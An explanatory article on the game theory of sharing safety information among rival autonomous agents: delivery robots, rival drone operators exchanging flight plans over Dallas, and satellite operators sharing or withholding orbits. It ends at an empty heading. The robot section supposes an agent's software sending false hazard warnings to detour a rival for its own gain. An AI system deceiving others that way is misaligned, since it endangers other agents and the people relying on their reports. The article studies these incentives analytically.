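# Cooperation on safety among self-interested autonomous agents with separate missions

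## What agents with separate missions can and cannot be expected to share

Drones, satellites, cars and software programs often work in the same space for different owners. Each is an autonomous *agent*, a system that chooses its own actions, and each has a *mission*, a task it carries out for its owner and in which the other agents have no stake. These agents can avoid many accidents by exchanging *safety information*: their positions, planned paths and the hazards they have observed. No common employer obliges them to share it, so whether they do, and whether what they share is true, depends largely on what each stands to gain. This makes the subject a branch of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on the choices of others.

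Much research on groups of AI agents concerns an easier situation, in which several agents split up one overall task. *Instantiating the Knowledge Plane* (2026) contrasts this with computer networks run by separate organisations, where agents that do not fully trust one another pursue their own objectives. An agent may not know the others' objectives, and these may not even be compatible with its own. Each agent has to decide what to disclose, to whom and when.

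The running example is two delivery robots that work on the same pavements. Robot A carries groceries for one firm and robot B carries them for its rival. The firms are the *operators*, which run the agents and decide what they disclose. Both robots are *self-interested*, meaning that each chooses whatever best serves its own mission and safety and gives no weight to the other's results. Neither is malicious, but robot A's software takes account of robot B's losses only if they change how many groceries robot A delivers.

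### A shared constraint is not a shared objective

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis divides an agent's goals into two groups. Invariant goals are constraints that must hold at every moment, such as never colliding with anything. Transient goals are targets that the agent drops once it reaches them, such as completing a parking manoeuvre. The two robots have separate transient goals, since each delivers its own parcels to its own doorsteps. They share only one invariant goal, which is to avoid colliding with each other.

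If one firm owned both robots and counted only total deliveries, they would share an objective, and robot A would gain from passing on anything that helped robot B. Having similar goals is not enough to create this incentive. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that two agents competing for a prize that only one can win have symmetric goals but not identical ones. Robots racing for the same customer are in that position. They have mixed motives, the term *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses for the broad middle ground between pure common interest and pure conflict.

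A shared constraint can sometimes align agents almost as well as a shared objective. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two autonomous vehicles on one road, where the harm of a crash so far exceeds the gain from a risky overtaking manoeuvre that their goals can be treated as almost identical. But this reasoning applies only to accidents that hurt both parties. If robot B drops a wheel into a pothole that robot A has already passed, robot A loses nothing, so the shared constraint does not cover potholes, even though they are as much a safety matter as collisions.

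### Path messages and hazard reports

Suppose the robots approach each other and robot A announces that it will keep left. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) offers two tests for believing such an announcement. A message is *self-committing* if the speaker does best by carrying it out once the listener believes it. It is *self-signaling* if the speaker gains from being believed only when the message is true. Robot A's announcement passes both tests. If robot B believes it and moves to the other side, robot A does best by keeping left as announced. A false announcement would send both robots to the same side, so telling the truth about its path protects robot A as well as robot B.

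This breaks down when the agents' paths conflict. At a gap wide enough for only one robot, each gets through sooner if the other waits, so each has a reason to announce that it is going first. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Chicken. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1.5, the one who swerves gets 0.5, and both get 0 if neither swerves. Even players who can communicate freely may therefore collide.

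A *hazard report* is a message stating that the sender has or has not observed a danger at some place. Self-interest alone favours withholding it. By the time robot A can describe a pothole, it has passed it, so the report helps only robot B. Robot A's operator pays for the transmission and may reveal something about its routes and customers. Sifakis asks why an agent with its own goals would share knowledge at all, and expects hoarding and *free riding* (using others' safety information without supplying one's own) unless norms, incentives and sanctions discourage them; better communication protocols would not be enough.

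Competition adds a motive to lie. If the next order goes to whichever robot is free first, robot A can win it by sending robot B on a detour with a false warning about a clear street. Falsely reporting that a broken street is clear could do more damage, but it is also riskier for robot A, since a stranded robot may block the pavement for everyone. Robot A's software can produce either lie without any ill will if robot B's delay raises robot A's deliveries and the software selects messages by their effect on deliveries.

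Methods that treat every false report as an honest mistake are vulnerable to agents that lie. *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues, 2025) models vehicles with separate destinations that exchange true-or-false beliefs, such as whether a pedestrian is blocking the road. It ranks the vehicles by attributes such as distance and viewing angle. Under its expert-based rule, a vehicle drops its own belief when all the better-placed vehicles it consults disagree with it. This is a sensible way to correct perception errors, but it could backfire against a liar. A robot that has just passed a pothole has the best view of it, so it would rank as the most trustworthy source even if it lied about the pothole.

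### A game of reporting and silence

A small game shows how strong the incentive to stay silent is and what can overcome it. In each round, each of two robots has seen a hazard on the other's route, and both choose at the same time whether to report it. Reporting lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 4.

| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −1, B gets 4 |
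| **A stays silent** | A gets 4, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If robot B reports, robot A gets 4 from silence and 3 from reporting. If robot B stays silent, robot A gets 0 from silence and −1 from reporting. Robot A does better by staying silent in both cases, and the same holds for robot B. Mutual silence is therefore the only *equilibrium* of a single meeting, meaning the only set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Both robots get 0, although each would have got 3 if both had reported. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* gives the general version, in which helping lowers the donor's payoff by *c* and raises the recipient's by *b*. Here *c* is 1 and *b* is 4.

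Now let the robots meet again and again without a fixed end, and let each follow a harsh rule: report every time, but after a single lapse by either side, never report again. Write *d* for the weight that an operator puts on the next round relative to the present one. It combines impatience with the chance that there will be a next round at all. Reporting for ever is worth

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*).

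A robot that fails to report gets 4 once and 0 from then on. Continuing to report is at least as good when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4, which means *d* must be at least 1/4. In general, *d* must be at least *c*/*b*, so reporting is easiest to sustain when reports take little effort and the hazards are serious. The threat to stop sharing is believable because, once sharing has ended, neither robot gains by being the only one to report.

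A threshold of 1/4 is low, since an operator that cared equally about all rounds would need only a one-in-four chance of another meeting. But the calculation depends on several assumptions that may not hold on real streets.

Punishment depends on noticing lapses, and robot B may never learn that robot A saw the pothole and kept quiet. If robot B's operator notices only half of all lapses, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.4, and if it notices one in ten, to about 0.77. An innocent failure to spot a pothole can also be mistaken for a lapse, and under the harsh rule one such failure ends all sharing for good. Tit-for-tat, where each robot starts by reporting and then copies the other's last move, is milder. It needs the same weight of 0.25 in this game, but a robot that has lapsed can win back the other's reports by reporting during one round of punishment.

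Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) note in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* that cooperation through repeated meetings requires each party to keep track of past interactions. This works only if identities last and the same partners meet again. A robot that can reappear under a new name can leave its record behind, and in a large fleet two particular robots may never meet twice. One way for strangers to share what they know of past interactions is a reputation score, a number that summarises an agent's past conduct.

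There must also be no known last meeting. If both firms know that the hundredth meeting is the last, each does better by staying silent in it. Nothing done in the ninety-ninth can change that, so each stays silent in the ninety-ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting. The robots also have to alternate roles. If robot A always travels an hour ahead of robot B, robot A does all the reporting and gets nothing back, however often they meet.

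Rivalry further raises the weight that the robots must place on the future for sharing to last. If every unit one robot gains takes half a unit of business from the other, the threshold rises to 2/3. If it takes a full unit, mutual reporting leaves both where they began, and no weight on the future can support it. Even under the most favorable assumptions, mutual silence remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, so sharing may never start even where it could last.

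### How much talk alone can convey

In the reporting game, an agent can stay silent but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into two classes by whether the sender can lie. In the first, the information is verifiable, so a sender can withhold it but cannot falsify it. A photograph with a trustworthy time and place attached might fit this class. The second is *cheap talk*, which Farrell and Rabin define as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages. A bare statement that Mill Street is impassable is close to cheap talk when the cost of sending it is negligible.

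Cheap talk can be useful when the agents' interests are close enough. As Farrell and Rabin explain, a misinformed listener acts badly, and in that case the speaker suffers too. The path message works for this reason. At the other extreme, if robot A gains from robot B taking a detour whatever the state of the street, robot A would send the same warning in every case, and robot B can learn nothing from it.

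*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the central result for the cases in between. It proves that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's reveals, in equilibrium, only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Under further assumptions, the best such equilibrium is more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer.

In a numerical example, the damage to a street lies between 0 (none) and 1 (impassable), with every value equally likely. Robot B's best response is a level of caution equal to the damage. Robot A's firm profits a little from robot B's slowness, so it would like that level to be higher by a fixed amount, called the bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its own ideal. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for the honesty of language models, tabulates the equilibria of this model.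 With a bias of 0.12, robot A can meaningfully report only whether the damage is below or above 0.26. Robot B responds with caution of 0.13 to the first message and 0.63 to the second.

If the damage is 0.2, robot A's firm would like caution of 0.32, slightly more than the truth warrants. Robot B can respond only with 0.13 or 0.63, and 0.13 is closer. The firm would gain from a small exaggeration, but the vague language allows only a large one, which would leave it worse off, so robot A reports truthfully. If robot B tried to respond to exact figures, robot A could exaggerate each one slightly, and the figures would lose their meaning.

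The number of usable messages falls quickly as the agents' interests diverge. It is seven at a bias of 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. At 0.25 or above, messages convey no information. Messages are also least precise about the most severe conditions, where precision matters most. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows that each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. At a bias of 0.04, the message for the most severe conditions covers everything from 0.51 to 1, so robot B cannot distinguish a rough street from an impassable one.

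Two cautions apply to these results. First, an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores all messages always exists alongside the informative ones. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie, because people start from the usual meaning of words and then judge whether to believe them. Rival firms' robots start from shared meanings only if their engineers build them in. Second, real receivers may be less wary than the theory assumes. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes a pattern of credulity, in which receivers give biased messages too much weight even though they know the sender's incentives. A credulous robot B would benefit more from honest reports but would also be easier to send down the wrong street.

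Operators can overcome some of these limits by changing the rules. Rules are *incentive-compatible* if honest reporting is each agent's best choice under them. Honesty is already the best choice for the announcement about keeping left, but hazard reports between rivals usually need special rules. Designers have tried several, including paying for reports that prove true. A neutral mediator can also help. Farrell and Rabin observe that a mediator can collect information from both sides and release only part of it, which informal talk may not allow. For example, a mediator could take both robots' full routes and disclose only the corner where they would meet.

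### Four questions for any arrangement

Schemes for sharing safety information differ widely in their technology, but the same four questions apply to each of them.

1. *What do the agents share?* A planned path and a report of a hazard already passed give the sender very different reasons to speak.
2. *Why would an agent share it honestly?* The reason may be its own protection, the prospect of future reports in return, a payment or a legal duty. Where nobody can name one, silence is the safer prediction.
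3. *How can the receiver check it?* Robot B can watch whether robot A keeps left. It can test a false all-clear only by driving into the pothole, and if it obeys a false warning it may never find out.
4. *What effect does the sharing have?* Honest messages do not settle this, because accidents depend on how the receivers react. A true warning that makes robot B swerve off the pavement into traffic has made the street more dangerous.

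## Rival delivery drones that exchange flight plans over Dallas

Wing, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and Flytrex, a food delivery company, fly delivery drones over the same Dallas suburbs. They compete for customers, and no air traffic controller keeps their drones apart. Each company's software publishes where its drones are about to fly, reads the other company's plans and plans around them. These messages resemble robot A's announcement that it will keep left, so both companies have good reason to tell the truth about their paths, but less reason to limit how much airspace they reserve.

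### From flight plan to reservation

Such a system is called unmanned traffic management, or UTM. The companies follow ASTM's technical standard F3548-21, *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021). Each drone operator uses a *service supplier*, software that files and checks the operator's flight plans. An operator can hire a supplier or run its own.

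A flight plan is an *operational intent*, a chain of airspace blocks that contains the whole flight. Each block has horizontal edges, a floor, a ceiling, a start time and an end time. The start time is the earliest the drone might enter the block, and the end time is the latest it might leave. Operators add margins for wind, navigation errors and late departures, so a drone that flies accurately needs smaller blocks. A drone without a fixed route can reserve one large block for its entire flight.

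For each flight, the supplier goes through these steps:

1. *Draft.* It turns the planned flight into blocks.
2. *Discover.* It asks a shared directory which other suppliers have flights nearby. The directory holds only approximate locations and contact details. It sometimes returns a flight that is merely close, but it does not miss one that overlaps.
3. *Compare.* It requests the exact blocks from those suppliers and looks for conflicts. Two flights conflict if a block of one shares at least one point in space with a block of the other and their time ranges overlap.
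4. *Replan.* If there is a conflict, it looks for another time, height or route. The standard fixes how suppliers detect conflicts but leaves each free to resolve them in its own way. If no clear route exists, the flight does not go ahead.
5. *File.* It registers the plan, together with version numbers for the nearby flights it has checked. As Jessen (2025), in *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, explains, these numbers prove that the supplier used a current view of the airspace. If another firm has changed a nearby plan in the meantime, the supplier has to check again.
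6. *Update and end.* It activates the reservation when the operator is ready to fly, puts any change through the same check, and deletes the reservation afterwards.

Under the standard, regulators rank flights by importance, and a lower-ranked flight has to avoid a higher-ranked one. If the regulator forbids flights of equal rank from overlapping, the operator that planned first keeps its place.

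### Two flights that cross

Suppose flight A heads east for one firm, flight B heads north for its rival, and their routes cross above a car park. Both drones fly at 20 metres per second. Flight A's block of airspace at the crossing is 600 metres long, so the drone takes 30 seconds to cross it. Flight B's block is 400 metres long and takes 20 seconds. Each firm adds a margin of 15 seconds before and after. Flight A's firm files its plan first.

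| | Height | Time reserved | Expected time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flight A** | 40–70 m | 12:03:00–12:04:00 | 12:03:15–12:03:45 |
| **Flight B, first draft** | 50–80 m | 12:03:40–12:04:30 | 12:03:55–12:04:15 |
| **Flight B, revised** | 50–80 m | 12:04:10–12:05:00 | 12:04:25–12:04:45 |

In the first draft, the two flights' reservations overlap above the car park, between 50 and 70 metres, from 12:03:40 to 12:04:00. Suppliers compare whole reservations, including margins, so this counts as a conflict even though drone A should be gone ten seconds before drone B arrives.

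Firm B filed second, so it has to change its plan. It could fly higher or go around, but it chooses to take off 30 seconds later. This delays all of flight B's other blocks by 30 seconds too, so its supplier has to check each one again before filing.

Suppose a gust pushes drone A out of its block. Its supplier marks the flight *nonconforming* and adds an extra block around the area where the drone might go. The extra block is allowed to overlap flight B's reservation because its purpose is to warn others. Firm B's supplier receives a notice and can ask for drone A's current position, which rivals cannot request while a flight keeps to its plan. Firm B then decides for itself whether to wait, turn or carry on.

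If drone A returns to its block, the supplier removes the extra one. If the drone stays outside past a time limit, or its operator loses control of it, the flight becomes *contingent*. The supplier then replaces the original plan with blocks that cover wherever the drone may still travel, and the flight cannot return to normal status. American operators started without this alert service. *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), a paper that the US government submitted to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, listed it among the capabilities still to come.

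ASTM estimates that planning flights this way makes mid-air collisions roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The estimate depends mainly on how many drones take part and how often they stray from their plans. The standard does not cover last-second avoidance, drones outside the system or most encounters with crewed aircraft, so operators need other safeguards for those.

### The record so far

On 30 July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised the delivery companies Wing and Zipline to share airspace around Dallas. Their drones could fly beyond their pilots' sight, below 400 feet (about 120 metres) and away from crewed aircraft. The FAA (2024) called this a first for American aviation. Wing and Flytrex began exchanging flight plans in May 2025. According to Wing (2025), no two American delivery services had before used such an exchange in daily operations over a shared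 area.

Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (2026) reports that Wing and Flytrex made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace at two sites, Little Elm and Wylie, in January and February 2026. They flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, with more than ten hours of overlap a day. At Wylie, a Wing base is 1.36 miles (2.2 kilometres) from the centre of Flytrex's operations. Daily flights more than tripled from January to February, and the companies reported no airspace conflicts.

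The companies supplied these figures themselves. Under the standard, a conflict is an overlap between two reservations, so "no conflicts" means that the software left no two plans overlapping. The result does not cover collisions, near misses or drones that strayed from their blocks. DroneDJ (2026) reported it as "zero airspace incidents", which is a broader claim. The reported figures also omit how many overlaps the software had to remove and how long flights waited as a result.

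Even a perfect safety record over this period would provide little evidence about the rate of rare accidents. With 95% confidence, 8,000 flights without a collision would rule out only collision rates above about one in 2,700 flights.

There is also some doubt about how automatic the system was. The companies describe software that adjusts flight paths without manual coordination. But *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* (2025), a study for the FAA by the non-profit research organisation CNA, states that operators in Dallas resolved conflicts manually, case by case. CNA's project ran from September 2024 to September 2025, so the study may describe an earlier stage than the 2026 results do.

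### Why a false path rarely pays

A Wing drone that flies outside its reserved blocks risks a collision, because Flytrex's software may send a drone through the same spot. Keeping a flight secret carries the same risk, but some satellite operators still withhold their paths.

Suppliers can check whether a drone stays inside the blocks of airspace in its declared plan, but the check is not fully independent. The operator's own supplier compares the drone's position reports with the plan, and the standard lets operators use their own monitoring methods if the regulator approves. Suppliers can also measure how often an operator's drones leave their reserved blocks over time, which helps identify repeat offenders. FAA's *UFT Final Report*, on an earlier field test, listed the lack of this long-term monitoring as a gap. Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP* reports that the later US project put it in place.

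Firms also need approval to take part. According to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)*, a supplier has to sign the industry's data-sharing agreement, pass an automated test of whether its software works with the others', and go through a safety review. The test uses software from the InterUSS project and includes attempts to tamper with another party's filed plan. A supplier that passes the review receives a letter of acceptance. By June 2025, twelve suppliers had signed the agreement. In such a small group, a firm that cheats cannot easily come back under a new name, and it stands to lose its business if the others or the FAA shut it out.

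This approval still works case by case. Operators need individual waivers or exemptions to fly beyond their pilots' sight, and AIN (2026) explains that each supplier's letter of acceptance applies only to specific waivers or exemptions. In August 2025 the FAA proposed permanent rules, under which Part 108 would govern these flights and Part 146 would let the FAA certify the companies that provide traffic services. The law firm Crowell notes that an operator could still act as its own provider. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final Part 108 rule was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline.

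### The temptation to reserve too much, too early

A reservation protects a drone if it contains the drone's true path, and including a lot of empty sky as well doesn't weaken that protection. In the example above, firm A could have reserved its block from 12:00 to 12:10 without losing anything, and flight B would have had to wait more than six minutes or find another route.

The standard does little to prevent this. ASTM intends blocks to be no larger than safety requires, but states this in a conceptual overview that isn't binding. The standard also sets no rules on fair access, and only requires suppliers to log data that could inform future rules. Its monitoring checks whether drones leave their blocks, so it can detect reservations that are too small but not ones that are too large. This gives operators worried about their compliance records another reason to reserve larger blocks.

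Filing early is tempting for similar reasons. An Airbus researcher warned in Aviation Today's *ATM Modernization* (2023) that operators could fill an area with flight plans, shut others out and then perhaps never fly.

The rule also favours some businesses over others even if nobody abuses it. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021) notes that first-come priority disadvantages operators who plan at short notice, although some of those involved consider it fair. A meal delivery company may receive an order minutes before the flight, while a building inspection firm can often file its flight plan well ahead.

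In *Fairness in Decentralized Strategic Deconfliction in UTM*, Evans, Egorov and Munn measured the advantage of filing flight plans early. They simulated two delivery firms that served the same area from warehouses 12 kilometres apart. One firm filed its plans up to 30 minutes before departure, and the other filed at departure. Any flight that conflicted with a previously filed plan waited on the ground until its route was clear.

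At 25 flights an hour per firm, early filing hardly mattered, and the firms' average delays never differed by more than nine seconds. At 100 flights an hour, a firm that filed 15 minutes ahead could operate almost as if its rival weren't flying, though the rival's average delay stayed under two minutes. At 250 flights an hour, the firm that filed 30 minutes ahead had an average delay of just over half an hour, while its rival's was more than an hour and three quarters.

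The simulated flights could wait but not reroute, which probably exaggerates the delays. On the other hand, Evans and colleagues compared exact flight paths, which take up less room than the blocks that real operators reserve. Their results therefore show what operators gain by filing early, but not what they gain by reserving oversized blocks.

Traffic over Dallas has been too light to test the problem. About 8,000 flights in 31 days is about 260 a day, or roughly 13 an hour at each of two sites for both companies combined, if flights are spread over ten hours. The lightest simulated case had 50 an hour. Busy hours in February must have been well above the average, but the lack of complaints about access would not be surprising at such densities.

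When many operators refile at once, which one files first can depend on network connection speed. Jessen simulated a sudden airspace restriction that forced 40 flights to replan through two suppliers. Under normal conditions, one supplier's flight always lost its place to a competitor's, but its chances improved as Jessen slowed the competitor's connection.

The same simulation revealed a safety problem, even though every plan in the queue was honest. When the 40 plans arrived within 30 seconds, each accepted plan made other suppliers' checks out of date, and some checks took nearly 30 seconds. A drone already in the air had only 60 seconds to replan before it had to declare a contingency, so waiting in the queue could use up almost half of that time.

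One remedy is to ignore the order of filing until shortly before departure. Evans and colleagues found that a cut-off of 250 seconds kept their fairness index at 0.95 or higher, where 1 means that delays burden both firms equally. The exact value depends on how heavily the index weights long delays. European regulation requires first-come-first-served authorisation, and *Scalable U-Space Authorization Workflow enabling Fairness and Capacity Management* (Carramiñana, Besada and colleagues, 2024) proposes deferring the decision for similar reasons.

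CNA tested a lottery to choose between conflicting flights. Combining the lottery with dividing flights into smaller blocks reduced delays and conflicts, although CNA cautions that other scenarios still need testing. A lottery removes the reward for filing first, but it could encourage firms to file extra plans if each plan counts as a separate entry. CNA's model also let operators declare their own priority level, with package delivery at the bottom and emergencies at the top. Without checks, a delivery firm would gain by declaring its flights more urgent than they are.

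Oversized blocks need a different remedy. *Leveraging UAV Autonomy for Minimum 4D Flight Authorization Volumes* (2026) gives a method for calculating the smallest reservation that will contain a flight. Regulators could use it to spot excessive claims, but the method alone gives firms no reason to ask for less. *Paying for Space* (2026) proposes charging for airspace, because operators may misstate their private costs if a planner simply asks for them.

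Evans and colleagues recount that US airlines once stopped telling the FAA about delays and cancellations, because the FAA allocated landing slots by estimated arrival time and an airline that reported honestly could lose its slot. The FAA and the industry then changed the rules so that airlines could keep those slots and use them for other flights. A similar rule for drones could reward operators for releasing airspace they no longer need. ASTM opened work on a new version of the drone standard in February 2023, and *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2023) lists priority, negotiation and fairness among its topics.

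## Satellite operators that share, withhold or misstate their orbits

Unlike drone companies over Dallas, which must file flight plans before sharing airspace with a rival, satellite operators can launch, change orbit and pass close to other companies' spacecraft without telling anyone. No global treaty or standard requires them to disclose where their satellites are or when they will move, as Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice-president for its Starlink internet satellites, told a congress in Turkey in October 2026. According to UA.News' *SpaceX calls for data sharing after dangerous Starlink close approaches*, Starlink satellites had avoided about 650 active satellites of other companies over the previous few months, and only about half belonged to operators that share their predicted orbits with SpaceX.

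Satellite operators, like the delivery robots, share an interest in avoiding crashes, and because collisions in orbit are far worse, we might expect operators to be more open about their paths. *Encrypted Computation of Collision Probability for Secure Satellite Conjunction Analysis* (Suh, Hibbard and colleagues, 2024) describes the crash between a dead Russian satellite and the working American satellite Iridium 33, which produced more than 1,800 pieces of debris at least 10 centimetres across. Many of these pieces will stay in orbit until the end of the century. Much of the danger from them falls on operators that had no part in the crash, which weakens each operator's own reason to prevent one. But the crash also destroyed both satellites, so this doesn't fully explain why operators keep their paths secret.

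### How a Starlink satellite decides to move

An *ephemeris* is a table of a satellite's predicted positions at future times. A useful one accounts for planned manoeuvres and includes an estimate of how far off its predictions may be. Operators can upload ephemerides to Space-Track.org, where the US military's 19th Space Defense Squadron screens them for close approaches. The operators involved in a predicted close approach, or *conjunction*, receive a warning message. There were more than 600,000 of these messages a day in 2023, three times the rate of 2020, according to *Semi-Decentralized Multi-Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Under Communication Constraints* (Kim, Al-Husseini and colleagues, 2026).

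If an operator shares nothing, other operators depend on radar and telescopes, which usually observe an object only a few times a day. Those observations show where a satellite has been, but not what maneuvers its operator has planned.

Starlink satellites respond to warnings without waiting for human approval. In its latest report to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), SpaceX (2026) states that a satellite manoeuvres when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. The usual threshold is 1 in 10,000, so Starlink reacts to risks more than 300 times smaller.

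A simplified calculation shows how the two thresholds work. Suppose two satellites should pass 500 metres apart, and would touch if their centres came within 10 metres of each other. If the error in their predicted separation has a standard deviation of *s* metres in each direction across the line of flight, the collision probability is about

(10² / 2*s*²) × e^(−500² / 2*s*²).

| Error in the prediction (*s*) | Collision probability | Customary threshold | Starlink threshold |
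|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 2 in 100 million | Stay | Stay |
| 500 m | 1.2 in 10,000 | Move | Move |
| 5,000 m | 2 in 1 million | Stay | Move |

With precise data, neither satellite has to manoeuvre. With very poor data the calculated probability of a collision falls again, but only because the satellites could be almost anywhere. An operator that follows the customary threshold would then not manoeuvre, even though it knows least about this case. Starlink's low threshold partly makes up for data that other operators don't supply. Honest estimates of error also matter, because in this example an operator that claims an error of 100 metres when the true figure is 500 makes a pass that calls for a manoeuvre look safe.

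SpaceX reports its avoidance manoeuvres to the FCC twice a year. It counted 148,696 from June to November 2025, according to *SpaceX*, an Altagrove article on that filing. From December 2025 to May 2026 it counted 207,152, and its second-generation satellites made 142,015 of these. The total for the 12 months is 355,848, or about 975 a day. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* puts this total at more than three times the number in 2024.

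These totals depend on how cautious the operator is as well as on how dangerous the orbits are. SpaceX counted 144,404 manoeuvres in the half-year to May 2025, during which it lowered its threshold for manoeuvring. In *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, de Selding warned that this change made it difficult to draw conclusions about conditions in orbit. But the two later filings give the same threshold, so the change does not explain the 39% rise between them. The fleet's growth from more than 9,000 satellites in late 2025 to more than 11,000 by October 2026 probably explains part of that rise.

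### The close approach of December 2025

On 10 December 2025 the Chinese company CAS Space launched nine satellites on a Kinetica-1 rocket from the Jiuquan launch centre to an altitude of about 550 kilometres, where thousands of Starlink satellites were already flying. Nicolls soon complained on X that one of the nine had passed 200 metres from Starlink-6079. He wrote that, as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the deployment with the operators of satellites in the area.

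Wall (2025), in *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says*, quotes two replies from CAS Space. The company said that it times every launch to avoid known satellites and debris, and that this procedure is mandatory. It added that the encounter, if confirmed, happened nearly 48 hours after the rocket released the satellites, when the launch mission was long over. CAS Space owned none of the nine satellites, so on this view their operators were responsible for any further coordination.

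Emposat, a Chinese company, provided tracking and control for nearly all the satellites on board. Its vice-president, Cao Meng, said the reported distance needed verification because the United States tracks Chinese objects from outside, with uncertain accuracy. According to Ma's *Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach*, Cao also thought SpaceX was using the episode to press others to publish their ephemerides, a matter he believed governments should settle. Emposat was better placed than most to check the distance, but Ma mentions no figure from the company.

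Outsiders had trouble identifying the satellite. Particle.news' *Starlink Says Chinese Payload Passed 200 Meters From Its Satellite* cites public tracking data that pointed to object 67001 and a pass at 06:42 UTC on 12 December. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell later gave object 66993 and a time of 03:30 in Jonathan's Space Report (2025). He thought it might be an imaging satellite from the United Arab Emirates, and wrote that it "appears" to have come dangerously close. The earlier time fits CAS Space's "nearly 48 hours" better, since the rocket had lifted off at 04:03 on 10 December. China in Space guessed in *SpaceX Alleges Close Approach of China-Launched Satellite to Starlink Constellation* that the object was one of three small satellites with little or no propulsion, from Egypt, Nepal and a Chinese university. If so, its operator could have warned SpaceX but could not have moved the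 satellite out of the way.

McDowell agreed with CAS Space that two days after launch is beyond the period that launch screening usually covers. He also wrote that American tracking data came too late for SpaceX to make an avoidance manoeuvre, although the US Space Force had published orbits for this launch faster than for similar ones. SpaceX describes a general gap after launch screening ends, because the military can take from a day to several weeks to catalogue new satellites so that it can screen them. Until then, the satellites' operators may be the only ones with usable data.

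SpaceX releases its own satellites at about 300 kilometres, below most working spacecraft. It arranges temporary catalogue numbers in advance and uploads ephemerides as soon as it can, typically several hours after release. The nine satellites from Jiuquan, by contrast, went straight to a busy altitude. CAS Space may have followed its procedure fully while SpaceX still received no data, so neither account implies that the other company acted in bad faith.

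### Strategy, incapacity and error

SpaceX's complaints to the FCC cover much more than this launch. SpaceX lists the ways other operators fail to report their orbits and does not sort them by motive, but the details are enough to do so roughly.

| Failure | Likeliest cause | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| No ephemerides, or long gaps | Strategy or incapacity | Some operators have secrets to protect, while others lack precise data |
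| Data too late for screening | Incapacity, sometimes strategy | Many operators contact their satellites only at intervals, but delay also keeps a plan secret for longer |
| Sharing only before planned manoeuvres, or after radar finds a likely collision | Mostly strategy | The operator can produce the data, and does so when its own satellite needs protection |
| Physically impossible orbits | Error | A path that dips into the atmosphere, for a satellite in a stable circular orbit, would fool nobody |
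| Wrong paths or understated uncertainty | Mostly error or incapacity | SpaceX itself often blames unreliable thrusters and poorly planned manoeuvres |

Very little of this behaviour looks like lying. A false ephemeris endangers the satellite it describes, so an operator with something to hide does better to publish nothing. Sharing only when one's own satellite is at risk looks the most calculated, but it may have an innocent cause, since a small company might prepare ephemerides by hand and only when necessary.

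SpaceX is an interested party because it competes with some of these operators, owns about two-thirds of the active satellites in low orbit, and asks the FCC to require its rivals to do the same public reporting that it does. In its report, SpaceX does not count each kind of failure or name the operators responsible, though it says that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither ephemerides nor contact details. UA.News notes that some American, European and Japanese operators do not share either. SpaceX names the ten satellites that its own most often moved to avoid, of which five are Chinese and four belong to the company Satellogic, but it does not say whether their operators had shared ephemerides. These ten account for only about 6.5% of all the manoeuvres.

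*100 000 Starlink и 1 млн Starmind AI* (2026) reports that, over six months, SpaceX recorded about 164,000 conjunctions in which the closest approach came within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. Not all of these conjunctions were dangerous.

In 2021 China complained to the United Nations that it had twice moved its space station to avoid SpaceX's Starlink satellites. Listner, in *China, Article V, Starlink, and hybrid warfare*, quotes its complaint that one satellite was "continuously manoeuvring" by a strategy unknown to the Chinese. According to The Space Review, the United States replied that neither pass had met its criteria for an emergency warning, and that it knew of no Chinese attempt to make contact beforehand. Silverstein (2023), in *Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites*, suggests that the two governments may have used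 different data, models or ideas of acceptable risk.

SpaceX publishes Starlink ephemerides every hour. This helps others track satellites that manoeuvre autonomously, though a satellite may still leave its last published path before the next update. Silverstein warns that when both satellites in a conjunction can manoeuvre, each may dodge into the other's new path. To prevent this, each operator would need to know the other's planned manoeuvre as well as have accurate ephemerides of its original orbit.

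### Why operators keep quiet

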